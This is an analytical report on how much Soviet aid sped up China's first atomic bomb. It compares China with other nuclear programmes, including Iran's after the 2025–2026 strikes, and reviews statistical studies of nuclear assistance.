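Mao's forecast covered three kinds of weapon, of which the atomic bomb was the easiest, so it is misleading to say that China beat it by more than three years. Zhou's eight years are also misleading, because in the ministry's plan that was the target for having bombs in stock. The target for mastering the technology was five years, so a first test after five years and three months was close to schedule. The plan was made after the refusal, so it suggests that Chinese officials judged quite accurately what they could do without the model.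 It does not show how long they would have needed with it.

The May 1958 American estimate was about Soviet weapons on Chinese soil and contained no prediction about a Chinese bomb. American analysts did better by early 1964, when they could see from activity at the test site that a test was approaching, though they were wrong about which fissile material the bomb would use.

The Soviet forecast is the most useful because it assumed that Soviet specialists would stay. If the forecast was right that China needed at least two more years even with their help, their departure delayed uranium production by at most two years and seven months. However, Soviet leaders wanted their refusal to look harmless, so they had a reason to give a long estimate. If China could have produced uranium sooner with Soviet help, the departure delayed it by more than that. The Great Leap Forward may also have caused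 part of the delay.

### How the starting date changes the comparison

Comparisons of nuclear programmes often use elapsed time, but the result depends heavily on the starting date. The dates below for the first four nuclear powers come from MacKenzie, who gives only years, so the times are approximate.

| Starting point | Time to first test |
|---|---|
| United States, 1942 | 3 years |
| Soviet Union, 1945 | 4 years |
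| United Kingdom, 1947 | 5 years |
| France, 1955 | 5 years |
| China, approval of the programme, January 1955 | 9 years 9 months |
| China, 1957 accord, October 1957 | 7 years |
| China, start of construction at Lanzhou, spring 1958 | About 6½ years |
| China, Zhou's decision to go it alone, July 1959 | 5 years 3 months |
| China, departure of the last specialists, August 1960 | 4 years 2 months |

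Measured from January 1955, China was by far the slowest of the five, although it was the only one to receive so much equipment from another country. The help could still have been useful, because China had very few nuclear physicists in 1955 and spent much of the next few years training people and looking for uranium. Measured from August 1960, China was about as quick as the Soviet Union, but by then it already had a nearly finished enrichment plant, a research reactor and thousands of trained staff, much of it thanks to Soviet help. Counting from 1960 therefore leaves out most of the help being assessed.

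The dates for Britain (1947) and France (1955) raise the same problem. Britain had already taken part in the American wartime project, and France had set up an atomic energy commission in 1945.

When Chinese officials chose 1968 as the target for a hydrogen bomb, Liu Jie pointed out that this would make China the fastest country to go from a first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb. China succeeded in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic test, and Zhang confirms that this was the shortest interval among the first five nuclear powers. But a small group at the Institute of Atomic Energy had been studying the theory since December 1960, so China's designers had worked on the hydrogen bomb for six years.

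### Other influences on the pace

Some of China's leading physicists had trained in the West before the Soviet Union offered any help. When Igor Kurchatov and the Soviet nuclear minister proposed the aid in their 1954 letter, they named several whose abilities impressed them. Ichikawa identifies one as probably Peng Huanwu, who had studied under the physicist Max Born. Peng became deputy director of the Beijing weapons institute in April 1961 and later led its hydrogen bomb research. A country without such people would have learned less from the Soviet specialists and had more trouble replacing them after they left.

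Unlike the United States in 1942, China also knew that a bomb was possible and which methods of producing fissile material worked. But knowing that something is possible may give few clues about how to do it. While researching the hydrogen bomb, Chinese designers borrowed every foreign newspaper in the Beijing library, including all issues of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945. All they found was a sentence about a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller, with no hint of what it was.

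Domestic politics also slowed the programme, so some of the delay after the withdrawal had nothing to do with the Soviet Union. During the anti-rightist campaign, a purge of critics that began in 1957, officials labelled 30% of Peking University's physics graduates rightists and exiled them to the countryside. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise rapidly, began in 1958 and ended in famine, and by the early 1960s many members of the nuclear programme were starving. However, the leadership protected the programme from the worst of these campaigns, and a less favoured project might have collapsed.

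### How much time the help saved

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years. If they were right, China without that help would not have tested a bomb until 1979 at the earliest, more than 24 years after it approved the programme. By the dates above, each of the four earlier nuclear powers took less than a third as long. China was much poorer than they were and might have needed longer, but a claim this large needs evidence, especially when the people making it were taking credit for China's bomb.

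Shen and Xia conclude more modestly that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, and that no other country would have given it the same aid. Their claim about 1964 is convincing. The uranium came from the Lanzhou plant, which was full of Soviet equipment, and was ready only nine months before the test, so even a one-year delay there would have ruled out 1964. But they don't estimate how long the delay would have been, and their conclusion is as compatible with a first test in 1966 as with one in 1975.

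Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng give the Soviet Union less credit. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports their view that the programme's own strengths kept China on track for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. The article concludes that China did not depend on Soviet aid. That does not follow, since China may have been on track because of the aid it had already received. Liu and Liu also found that China had to solve a range of design, equipment and installation problems to build its nuclear fuel element plant. This suggests that China would have faced similar problems in many more places if the Soviets had never helped.

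The James Martin Center's view that the break helped China is easier to defend on political grounds than on technical ones. The Soviet Union had made clear in the 1959 letter that it would regard a Chinese test during a test ban as a threat to the agreement, and in August 1963 it signed a partial test ban with the United States and Britain. If China had still depended on Soviet supplies in 1964, Moscow could have threatened to cut them off, but it had little left to threaten with because it had already ended them.

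Soviet help probably saved very different amounts of time in the two strands. In design the saving looks small. Soviet lecturers explained the basic principles in 1958, but China never received the model, and its own physicists finished a theoretical design before China had any uranium for a bomb. They also worked out the hydrogen bomb by themselves. Much of this account comes from the people who did the work, and they had reason to emphasise what China did alone. The Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) describes how former weapons staff began publishing their recollections in the 1990s, and how Zhang used them for a new history of the programme in 2025.

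Soviet help probably saved much more time on fissile material. Soviet experts also helped in 1958 to design a production line for fusion fuel at Baotou, so even the hydrogen bomb, which Zhang describes as built without foreign help, benefited from Soviet assistance. France offers a rough comparison for enrichment. Zhou told colleagues in May 1965 that the French, who had been working on it for years, would not have their uranium plant in production until 1969. This was a rival's forecast, and France was in less of a hurry because it already had plutonium bombs, but it suggests that a richer country with an earlier start could still be years behind China.

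Without the Soviet machines, China might have concentrated on plutonium instead. The reactor at Jiuquan began operating in October 1966, but the site separated its first weapons-grade plutonium only in September 1968, nearly four years after China's first test. Lanzhou probably saved less time than that, because China had put the reactor aside to finish Lanzhou and would surely have built it faster if it had been the only route. The reactor project had also begun with Soviet help, so the 1968 date is little guide to how long China would have needed with none at all. Soviet help with fissile material probably saved China years rather than months, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

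## Outside help in other countries' programmes

China received equipment, training and some instruction in weapon design, so its history alone can't show how much each kind of help matters. Other countries received different mixes. Spies gave the Soviet Union a design, while France gave Israel a reactor and help with a reprocessing plant. Pakistan took centrifuge technology from Europe and reportedly received a finished bomb design from China. Libya and Iraq bought a lot of equipment but never built a bomb. Iran has lost most of its enrichment plants to bombing but still has many of the people who built and ran them.

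### The Soviet Union: a design without the uranium

Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of a working bomb, which China was promised but never received. Dennis calls David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) the standard source on the Soviet programme. In Holloway's account, uranium supply and plant construction determined how quickly the programme advanced.

The Soviet Union had mined very little uranium by the end of the war. In 1945 a Soviet team searching Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, later said the find had saved about a year. He started an experimental reactor in December 1946, and a reactor in the Urals began producing plutonium in the summer of 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, within months of having enough plutonium for it. China also tested its first bomb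 soon after producing its first weapons-grade uranium.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Holloway thought that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, so spying saved two or three years at most. That is still a lot if fissile material was the main constraint. But the spies also reported on reactors and isotope separation, which helped Soviet officials decide what to build, so not all of the time saved was in weapon design.

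### Israel: a reactor and a reprocessing plant

France agreed in 1957 to build Israel a reactor at Dimona. In *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Kroenig (2010) dates the most important French help to 1959 to 1965, and notes that Israel is widely believed to have built its first weapon by 1967. At a 2010 discussion at the think tank Carnegie, he said that France had helped with the reprocessing plant at Dimona and let Israeli scientists watch a French nuclear test. France reportedly supplied weapon designs as well.

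Kroenig calls such help "sensitive nuclear assistance", a term that covers fissile material, weapon designs, and technology for enrichment or reprocessing. Israel received more help with plutonium than China did, because Soviet help in that area had hardly begun when it stopped. But Israel still had to buy uranium and heavy water for its reactor abroad, and provide its own scientists and engineers.

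Israel's programme took about ten years from the agreement to the first weapon, similar to China's nine years and nine months. The Israeli figure is less certain because Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons or acknowledged a test that would date the first one.

Kroenig argues that governments rarely give sensitive assistance for money. They are more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with them, and less likely to help one they could invade, because its nuclear weapons would limit their freedom to use force. French help to Israel fits this pattern. France wanted to weaken Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was interfering in French-ruled Algeria, and it had no plans to fight Israel. Soviet help to China fits only partly. The United States was a common enemy, but the Soviet Union had a long border with China and gave up a military advantage by helping it.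 Khrushchev's need for Mao's political support, which Shen and Xia emphasise, explains why he took that risk.

### Pakistan: centrifuges from Europe and a design from China

Pakistan began its weapon programme in 1972. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, was then working in the Netherlands, where he learned about the Dutch gas centrifuge programme and stole information from it. He brought home designs and some practical experience of the industry. Pakistan still had to obtain the parts, build the plant and learn to run it. Khan bought much of what he needed through a network of foreign companies. David Albright, a specialist in illicit nuclear trade, told a Carnegie audience that most of these companies didn't know what they were contributing to.

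China was worried about India and helped Pakistan with enrichment. According to Carnegie's summary, China also gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough HEU for two bombs. The Wisconsin Project's *China Nuclear Milestones* records that American intelligence discovered the transfer in 1983, and that China had already tested the design. A tested design is worth much more than an untested one like the one the Nth Country physicists produced.

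Dennis, however, thinks that the Chinese gift did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the weapon. This is plausible for the design but less convincing for the uranium, since with enough material for two bombs, Pakistan would not have needed its own plant to build those two. He does not compare dates to support his view, and the public record would hardly allow it. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, but it could probably have built a bomb much earlier. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

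### The Khan network and the chain back to Moscow

Khan later sold what he had acquired. Carnegie's summary lists four customers or would-be customers:

- Libya bought a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more of them, and a weapon design.
- Iran received an offer of 2,000 centrifuges in 1987 but bought only a few.
- North Korea received centrifuges, parts and designs.
- South Africa turned down centrifuge designs in 1989 because the price was too high.

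The network had no strict hierarchy, and most of its members wanted money. Western governments broke it up in 2003, but few members went to prison. Albright thought such networks were rare because they are hard to organise.

Pakistan's government denies that it approved the sales. Khan claimed both that he had permission to transfer centrifuges and that his network had acted without him. Neither side has produced proof. Albright interprets the evidence as showing that Pakistani officials supported the transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

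People sometimes describe a chain of proliferation from the Soviet Union to China, then to Pakistan, and then to Khan's customers. The evidence is much better for some links than for others.

| Transfer | Well documented | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China, 1955–1960 | The agreements, the equipment for Lanzhou, the training | Some deliveries and the content of the lectures on the bomb, known mainly from memoirs |
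| China to Pakistan, early 1980s | Very little from either government's records | A tested design, according to American intelligence, and HEU for two bombs |
| Khan network to other countries | Centrifuge sales, and the weapon design that Libya handed over | Approval by Pakistan's leaders, and the Chinese origin of the design |

Dennis's source for the uranium is a 2009 newspaper report based on Khan's accounts, and Khan had reason to show that governments had been doing what he was punished for. The evidence on the design is stronger because it comes from both American intelligence in 1983 and the documents Libya gave up in 2003, which reportedly contained Chinese text.

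Even if all the allegations are true, no single design passed from the Soviet Union to Libya. The Soviet Union never delivered the teaching model, so any design that China gave to Pakistan was Chinese work. Khan's centrifuges came from the Netherlands, while China's early uranium came from a diffusion plant. The Soviet Union contributed less directly, by helping China to build a uranium industry and train a generation of specialists. China then had material and designs to give away, and by that time the Soviet Union had no say in what China did with them.

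### Libya and Iraq: equipment without a bomb

Libya had wanted nuclear weapons since about 1970. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used what Khan was selling, and points out that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had also bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. If the complete system had arrived, Libya would have depended on Khan for all the skills to run it, and he could have sold the Libyans faulty equipment without their noticing. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, when much of the equipment was still in its packaging.

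The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared Libya with Iraq in *Unclear Physics* (2016), using interviews and documents from both countries. In her view, Iraq almost succeeded in building a bomb, but Libya never came close. She argues that Libya failed largely because Gaddafi had dismantled ordinary state institutions, which left nobody able to plan a large technical project or check its progress.

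Iraq had oil money and many more trained scientists than Libya. It bought a research reactor from France, but Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981. Iraq then secretly turned to enrichment and spent heavily on foreign equipment. International inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. By then, Iraq had produced far too little enriched uranium for a weapon.

Dennis blames part of this on Iraq's choice of calutrons, the electromagnetic separators that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Foreign intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's progress because they did not expect it to repeat a method from the 1940s. Even at Oak Ridge, he writes, a year of operation produced only enough uranium-235 for one bomb. He has the order of the American plants backwards, since the diffusion plant fed partly enriched uranium to the calutrons. But the correct order strengthens his argument,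 because Iraq had no diffusion plant to feed its calutrons.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more weight on management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that nuclear programmes succeed when scientists can work as professionals, and that many authoritarian leaders prevent this. These leaders set impossible deadlines, promote people for loyalty and interfere in technical choices, so good scientists lose their motivation. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is one of his main examples. If he is right, more money or equipment would not have solved the problem, and might have encouraged Saddam to start more projects than his scientists could manage.

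Braut-Hegghammer also blames management, but for too little competent supervision rather than the excessive interference that Hymans describes. She argues that the Iraqi programme drifted for much of the 1980s because Saddam's officials could not judge what the scientists were doing. A reorganisation late in the decade brought better results, and the programme was approaching a breakthrough when the war began. The small amount of uranium that Iraq had produced fits Hymans's account, but it could also mean that the reorganisation came too late to show in the output, and the war makes it impossible to know which explanation is right.

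China is a useful check on both of them. Mao was no less authoritarian than Saddam, but Nie Rongzhen and Zhou Enlai gave the Chinese programme's scientists freedom and supervised the work competently. How a government treats its nuclear programme therefore matters more than what type of government it is.

Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 article that Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 made matters worse. Before the raid, Iraq had kept the option of a bomb open but had no determined programme to build one. Afterwards Saddam had a stronger motive and still had his scientists, and he committed people and money to a secret programme. Governments now face the same question, on a much larger scale, about attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

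### Iran's uranium after the strikes

Iran's enrichment programme began with a few centrifuges bought from Khan's network and grew over more than three decades. In October 1997 China, another possible supplier, promised the United States that it would make no new nuclear deals with Iran. According to the Wisconsin Project, American intelligence found three months later that China was secretly negotiating to sell Iran a chemical for processing uranium, and American officials said China dropped the deal after they protested. By 2025 Iran could build and run centrifuges itself, so suppliers could no longer stop it by withholding complete machines.

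Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. Most of it contained no more than 5% uranium-235, but 440.9 kg contained up to 60%. This smaller stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By the formula for separative work given earlier, with 0.3% left in the waste, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the work needed to reach 90%, so a very small plant could do the rest.

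Nobody outside Iran knows where all of this uranium is, or whether it survived. Before the strikes, Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance. But FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favours pressure on Iran, reports that experts do not believe Iran has recovered the stocks buried at Isfahan, Natanz and Fordow. Iran might have moved some material from these sites before the strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran told the agency as the strikes began that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials, but did not explain what they were.

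The damage to the plants is clearer. The IAEA assesses that the attacks of June 2025 affected seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Thirteen other declared facilities were unaffected. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that Albright founded, estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). It saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at the bombed plants. The United States and Israel began attacking again on 28 February 2026. They damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab.

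Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild Iran's damaged nuclear facilities. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* adds that Tulsi Gabbard, the former US Director of National Intelligence, had reached the same conclusion about enrichment earlier in the year. Neither statement rules out work at other sites. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has in storage.

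The IAEA is particularly concerned about one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, as does the Institute for Science and International Security in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

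Inspectors can still visit the power station at Bushehr, but as of 19 November 2026 Iran had not let them return to the bombed sites. Iran argues that it can't allow normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". On 9 September the IAEA's board had voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, where FDD expects Russia and China to oppose new sanctions.

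### Whether Iran's know-how survived

Israel also tried to destroy Iran's know-how by killing the people who had it. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told reporters that the strikes of June 2025 had killed at least 14 leading scientists, nine of them on the first day. According to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, losing their tacit knowledge could have a profound effect on everything from running centrifuges to making the parts of a weapon work together. The strikes of 2026 killed more scientists.

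Tacit knowledge can make a nuclear programme either more or less resilient. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that nobody can dismantle knowledge as they would a centrifuge. Staff who have run a plant can rebuild it, but anything they never wrote down is lost if they die before training others. The programme's recovery therefore depends on how many people shared the knowledge, and outsiders know very little about that.

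Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*, which defends Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, claims that only a few people knew how all the parts of Iran's compartmentalised programme fitted together. It says those people are dead and, "as far as we know", left none of this knowledge in writing. But Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in an April 2025 interview that Iran had spread its nuclear knowledge across universities and research bodies, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* Israel killed him two months later. Each side had a motive for its claim, since Israel wanted the killings to look effective and Iran wanted them to look pointless.

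Both claims could be true, each for a different kind of work. Running thousands of centrifuges takes many technicians, so enrichment skills are probably widespread in Iran. Weapon design takes few people, and secrecy is a reason to keep their number down. If the 14 dead included most of Iran's designers, the loss would be serious, though less so for building a first, simple weapon.

Fear among Iran's nuclear scientists may delay its programme more than the deaths of their colleagues. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* says that Israel threatened a much larger group of scientists through social media and offered rewards to informants. The institute expects recovery to take far longer than after earlier assassinations. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that Iran would find successors but could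 not easily replace the lost experience, and that the successors might not want the work. Al Majalla reported that Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas, which suggests that Iran took the threat seriously.

Officials quoted by Dawn during the June 2025 war expected the killings to slow progress in the short term without much harm to Iran's nuclear knowledge. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reprinted a summer 2026 remark by Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations that "the capability is largely still there." But Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* reported that the Institute for Science and International Security judged in May 2026 that the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to make a weapon. The disagreement is partly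 about what counts as capability. Iran probably kept enough people to enrich uranium again, but it may need much longer to restore the workshops and teams for the weapon itself.

In 1960 China had a nearly finished plant but no weapons-grade uranium and few experienced operators. Iran in late 2026, by contrast, has experienced operators and, if its stockpile survived, uranium close to weapons-grade, but no plant that outsiders know to be working.

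### Comparing the cases

| Country | What came from outside | What was still missing | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Design information from spies, uranium from Germany | Plants and a steady uranium supply | 4 years (1945–1949) | First test in 1949 |
| China | Enrichment equipment, training, lectures | A finished design and promised uranium hexafluoride | 9 years 9 months (1955–1964) | First test in 1964 |
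| Israel | Reactor, reprocessing help, reportedly designs | Uranium and heavy water | About 10 years (1957–1967) | Probably a weapon by 1967, no acknowledged test |
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and parts, reportedly a tested bomb design and HEU | A working plant and people to run it | 26 years to a test (1972–1998), probably under 20 to a usable weapon | Tests in 1998 |
| Libya | Centrifuges, parts, a weapon design | Trained people and working institutions | More than 30 years (about 1970–2003) | Gave up the programme |
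| Iraq | French reactor, later equipment | Fissile material and good management | About 10 years (1981–1991) | War and inspections ended the programme |
| Iran | Centrifuges and designs from the Khan network | Since 2025, enrichment plants known to work | 39 years since Khan's offer (1987–2026) | Unresolved |

The four countries that built weapons all had capable scientists and governments that kept supporting them. Libya lacked both and made little progress, even though it received equipment and a weapon design. This suggests that outside help speeds up programmes that could already do much of the work but does little for others.

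But seven cases are too few to separate the causes. Libya had a smaller population, fewer engineers and worse management than Pakistan, so it's impossible to say which mattered most. The times are not strictly comparable either, because some end with a test and others with an estimate of when a weapon was ready. A long programme may also reflect a government's hesitation more than technical difficulty.

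Knowing the outcome also affects how people describe a programme. Historians look for bad management in Iraq because Iraq failed. In 1961, when China was in a famine and most of its Soviet-backed projects were unfinished, an observer could easily have predicted failure and blamed Mao. To test Hymans's theory fairly, someone would have to rate each programme's management before learning how it ended.

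Researchers know most about two programmes that failed, Iraq's and Libya's, and much less about how outside help contributed to some of those that succeeded. Inspectors examined both failed programmes after they ended, and Braut-Hegghammer could interview the people involved. Israel does not discuss its programme, and the governments of China and Pakistan have published little about their dealings with each other.

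## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Seven programmes are too few to show whether outside help generally makes a bomb more likely. Political scientists have therefore built data sets that cover every country, including the many that never wanted nuclear weapons. They can compare states that received help with states that did not, while allowing for differences in wealth, industry and security. However, very few countries have built a bomb, so even a large data set contains only a handful of successes.

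### Kroenig's test

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested whether states that receive sensitive nuclear assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical studies had examined why states want the bomb and what they can produce at home, but not what they import.

Kroenig's unit of analysis is the country-year, so China in 1963 is one observation and China in 1964 is another. The data run from 1945 to 2000, and the main model uses 5,901 country-years from 156 countries. For each one, he recorded whether the state acquired nuclear weapons that year, which he defined as its first test or, if it did not test straight away, its first assembly of a deliverable weapon.

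Kroenig also recorded whether the state had ever received sensitive assistance from another state, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. He did not count missiles, bombers, scientific exchanges, uranium prospecting or reactors. He included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it, and found twelve recipients: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

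He analysed the data with a Cox proportional-hazards model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βA + γZ)

Here h(t) is the hazard, roughly the chance that a state still without the bomb acquires one at time t. A is 1 if the state has received sensitive assistance and 0 otherwise. Z stands for the control variables, and h₀(t) is the hazard when A and all the controls are zero. The method compares each state that acquires the bomb with all the states that could have done so at that point but did not. The values of β and γ are those that best account for these comparisons.

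The controls cover income per head, industrial capacity, long-running rivalries, defence pacts with nuclear-armed states, democracy and foreign trade. A state counts as having industrial capacity if it makes steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

Kroenig's main estimate of β is 2.093. Since e^2.093 is about 8.1, a state that had received help was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb at any given time as a similar state that had not, which he reports as an increase of 711%. Without controls the ratio is about 28. Among the 18 countries that had weapon programmes it is 4.4, which suggests that part of the larger effect comes from differences in whether states wanted a bomb.

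The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.641, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 28 times. If the model is right, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

Industrial capacity has an even larger estimated effect, multiplying the hazard by about 31. Kroenig concludes that researchers should pay less attention to which states want nuclear weapons and more to which can produce them. He finds weaker evidence that demand matters. In two of the three models that included rivalries and alliances, states with a long-running rival were more likely to get the bomb and states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to.

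### How the data describe Soviet help to China

Kroenig codes China as receiving sensitive assistance from the Soviet Union from 1958, in both enrichment and reprocessing. The starting date is reasonable, since construction at Lanzhou began that spring. He leaves out the research reactor and the training at Dubna because they are not sensitive assistance under his definition.

Kroenig's coding of the type of help fits the archives less well. Soviet help with reprocessing had hardly begun when it stopped, and he does not count the Soviet lectures on the bomb as design help. These details do not affect his main result, because help with enrichment alone is enough to count China as a recipient, but they matter for anyone using his list to compare kinds of help.

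The variable also doesn't measure how much help a country received. A nearly finished enrichment plant counts the same as a few key components. China still counts as a recipient after August 1960, although the help had stopped by then. That is sensible for machines and training that stayed in the country, but it means that the data cannot show what difference the Soviet withdrawal made.

### Nine successes among thousands of observations

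Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and by Kroenig's coding three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The model compares states only at the moments when one of them acquires the bomb, so its 5,901 observations provide at most nine comparisons. The main model estimates the effects of nine variables from these. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. Some statisticians think that is too strict, but one per variable is very few.

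The table gives a rough calculation of how much the result depends on each case. It compares the rates at which countries got the bomb with and without help, then recalculates them with one or two countries moved from one group to the other. By the dates in Kroenig's article, the twelve recipients spent about 197 country-years between first receiving help and either getting the bomb or reaching the end of the data in 2000. That leaves about 5,704 country-years without help. The calculation leaves out his control variables, so the ratios differ from those in his models.

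| Coding | Successes with help | Successes without help | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Kroenig has it | 3 in 197 country-years | 6 in 5,704 | 14 |
| China counted as unaided | 2 in 190 | 7 in 5,711 | 9 |
| China and Israel counted as unaided | 1 in 181 | 8 in 5,720 | 4 |
| Britain counted as aided from 1945 | 4 in 205 | 5 in 5,696 | 22 |

China clearly received aid, but there is also a good case for recoding Britain as aided, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. That change alone raises the ratio by half.

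Kroenig did a similar check himself. His findings held when he removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but the effect of assistance was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two of them. He thought this unsurprising, because it left only one country that had acquired nuclear weapons with assistance. That is fair, but it also means that his general result about 156 countries depends on the histories of China, Israel and Pakistan.

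Uncertain dates are less of a problem. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first weapon to 1990, eight years before its first test, and his article gives both 1958 and 1959 for the start of French help to Israel. He tried other dates for when states acquired weapons and got similar results. Coding changes matter most when they move a success between the aided and unaided groups. Changing Pakistan's date to 1998 would not do that, because Pakistan had received help well before 1990.

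Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) raised a wider doubt about statistical studies of proliferation. Bell tested many variables from earlier studies, partly by checking how well they predicted cases he had held back from the analysis. He concluded that they did not explain the pattern of proliferation well.

### Civilian cooperation and technical aid

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that the danger extends well beyond sensitive assistance. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapon programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The finding covered training for nuclear scientists and the supply of research or power reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

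This contradicts a result in a footnote to Kroenig's article. Kroenig had tested whether foreign help building a research or power reactor also led to the bomb. Such help was associated with a lower likelihood of getting the bomb in every model, and the association was statistically significant in some. He suggested that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might be working as intended, with states giving up weapons in return for civilian technology. Kroenig was one of four writers who responded to Fuhrmann in 2010 in *Correspondence*, an exchange in the journal International Security.

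India shows how the two definitions lead to different conclusions. Its first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Kroenig does not count reactors as sensitive assistance, so he codes India as an unaided success, which lowers his estimate. India is one of Fuhrmann's two case studies.

Fuhrmann's data have a weakness too, because they record agreements, and suppliers do not always deliver what they promise, as the unfinished Soviet projects in China show. A government may also seek civilian help because it has already decided to build a bomb. China's leadership approved its weapon programme five days before signing the first nuclear agreement with Moscow. In yearly data both events fall in 1955, well before China had a bomb, so the civilian aid could easily appear to have caused a decision that came before it.

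In a third study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation projects for its member states. Many of these projects concern medicine or agriculture, but some deal with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), who edited the collection in which the study appeared, presented it as a continuation of Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's work. But Kroenig's main result is about whether states succeed in acquiring weapons, not whether they decide to pursue them, so Brown and Kaplow's finding neither confirms nor contradicts it.

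Other researchers think these studies make civilian help look more dangerous than it is. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a state technically more able to build weapons, but argues that it also makes a secret weapon programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Rebecca Gibbons's *Supply to Deny* (2020) argues that the focus on risky assistance has obscured how nuclear supply has supported efforts against proliferation. If suppliers can offer technology in return for restraint, some states that received help would have been more likely to build a bomb without it. Such cases are hard to identify in the data because researchers cannot observe what those states would have done without help.

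### Which states suppliers choose to help

Suppliers of nuclear technology choose which states to help, so the recipients may differ from other states in ways that a drug trial avoids by assigning patients to treatment at random. If suppliers choose states that were already close to a bomb, those states will succeed more often even if the help contributes nothing.

In his companion study of suppliers, Kroenig attributed sensitive help to shared enemies and other strategic interests rather than money. He also found that suppliers less vulnerable to pressure from a superpower were more likely to help. Fuhrmann found that strategic interests also shape civilian cooperation, in which suppliers favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* puts more weight on competition among suppliers.

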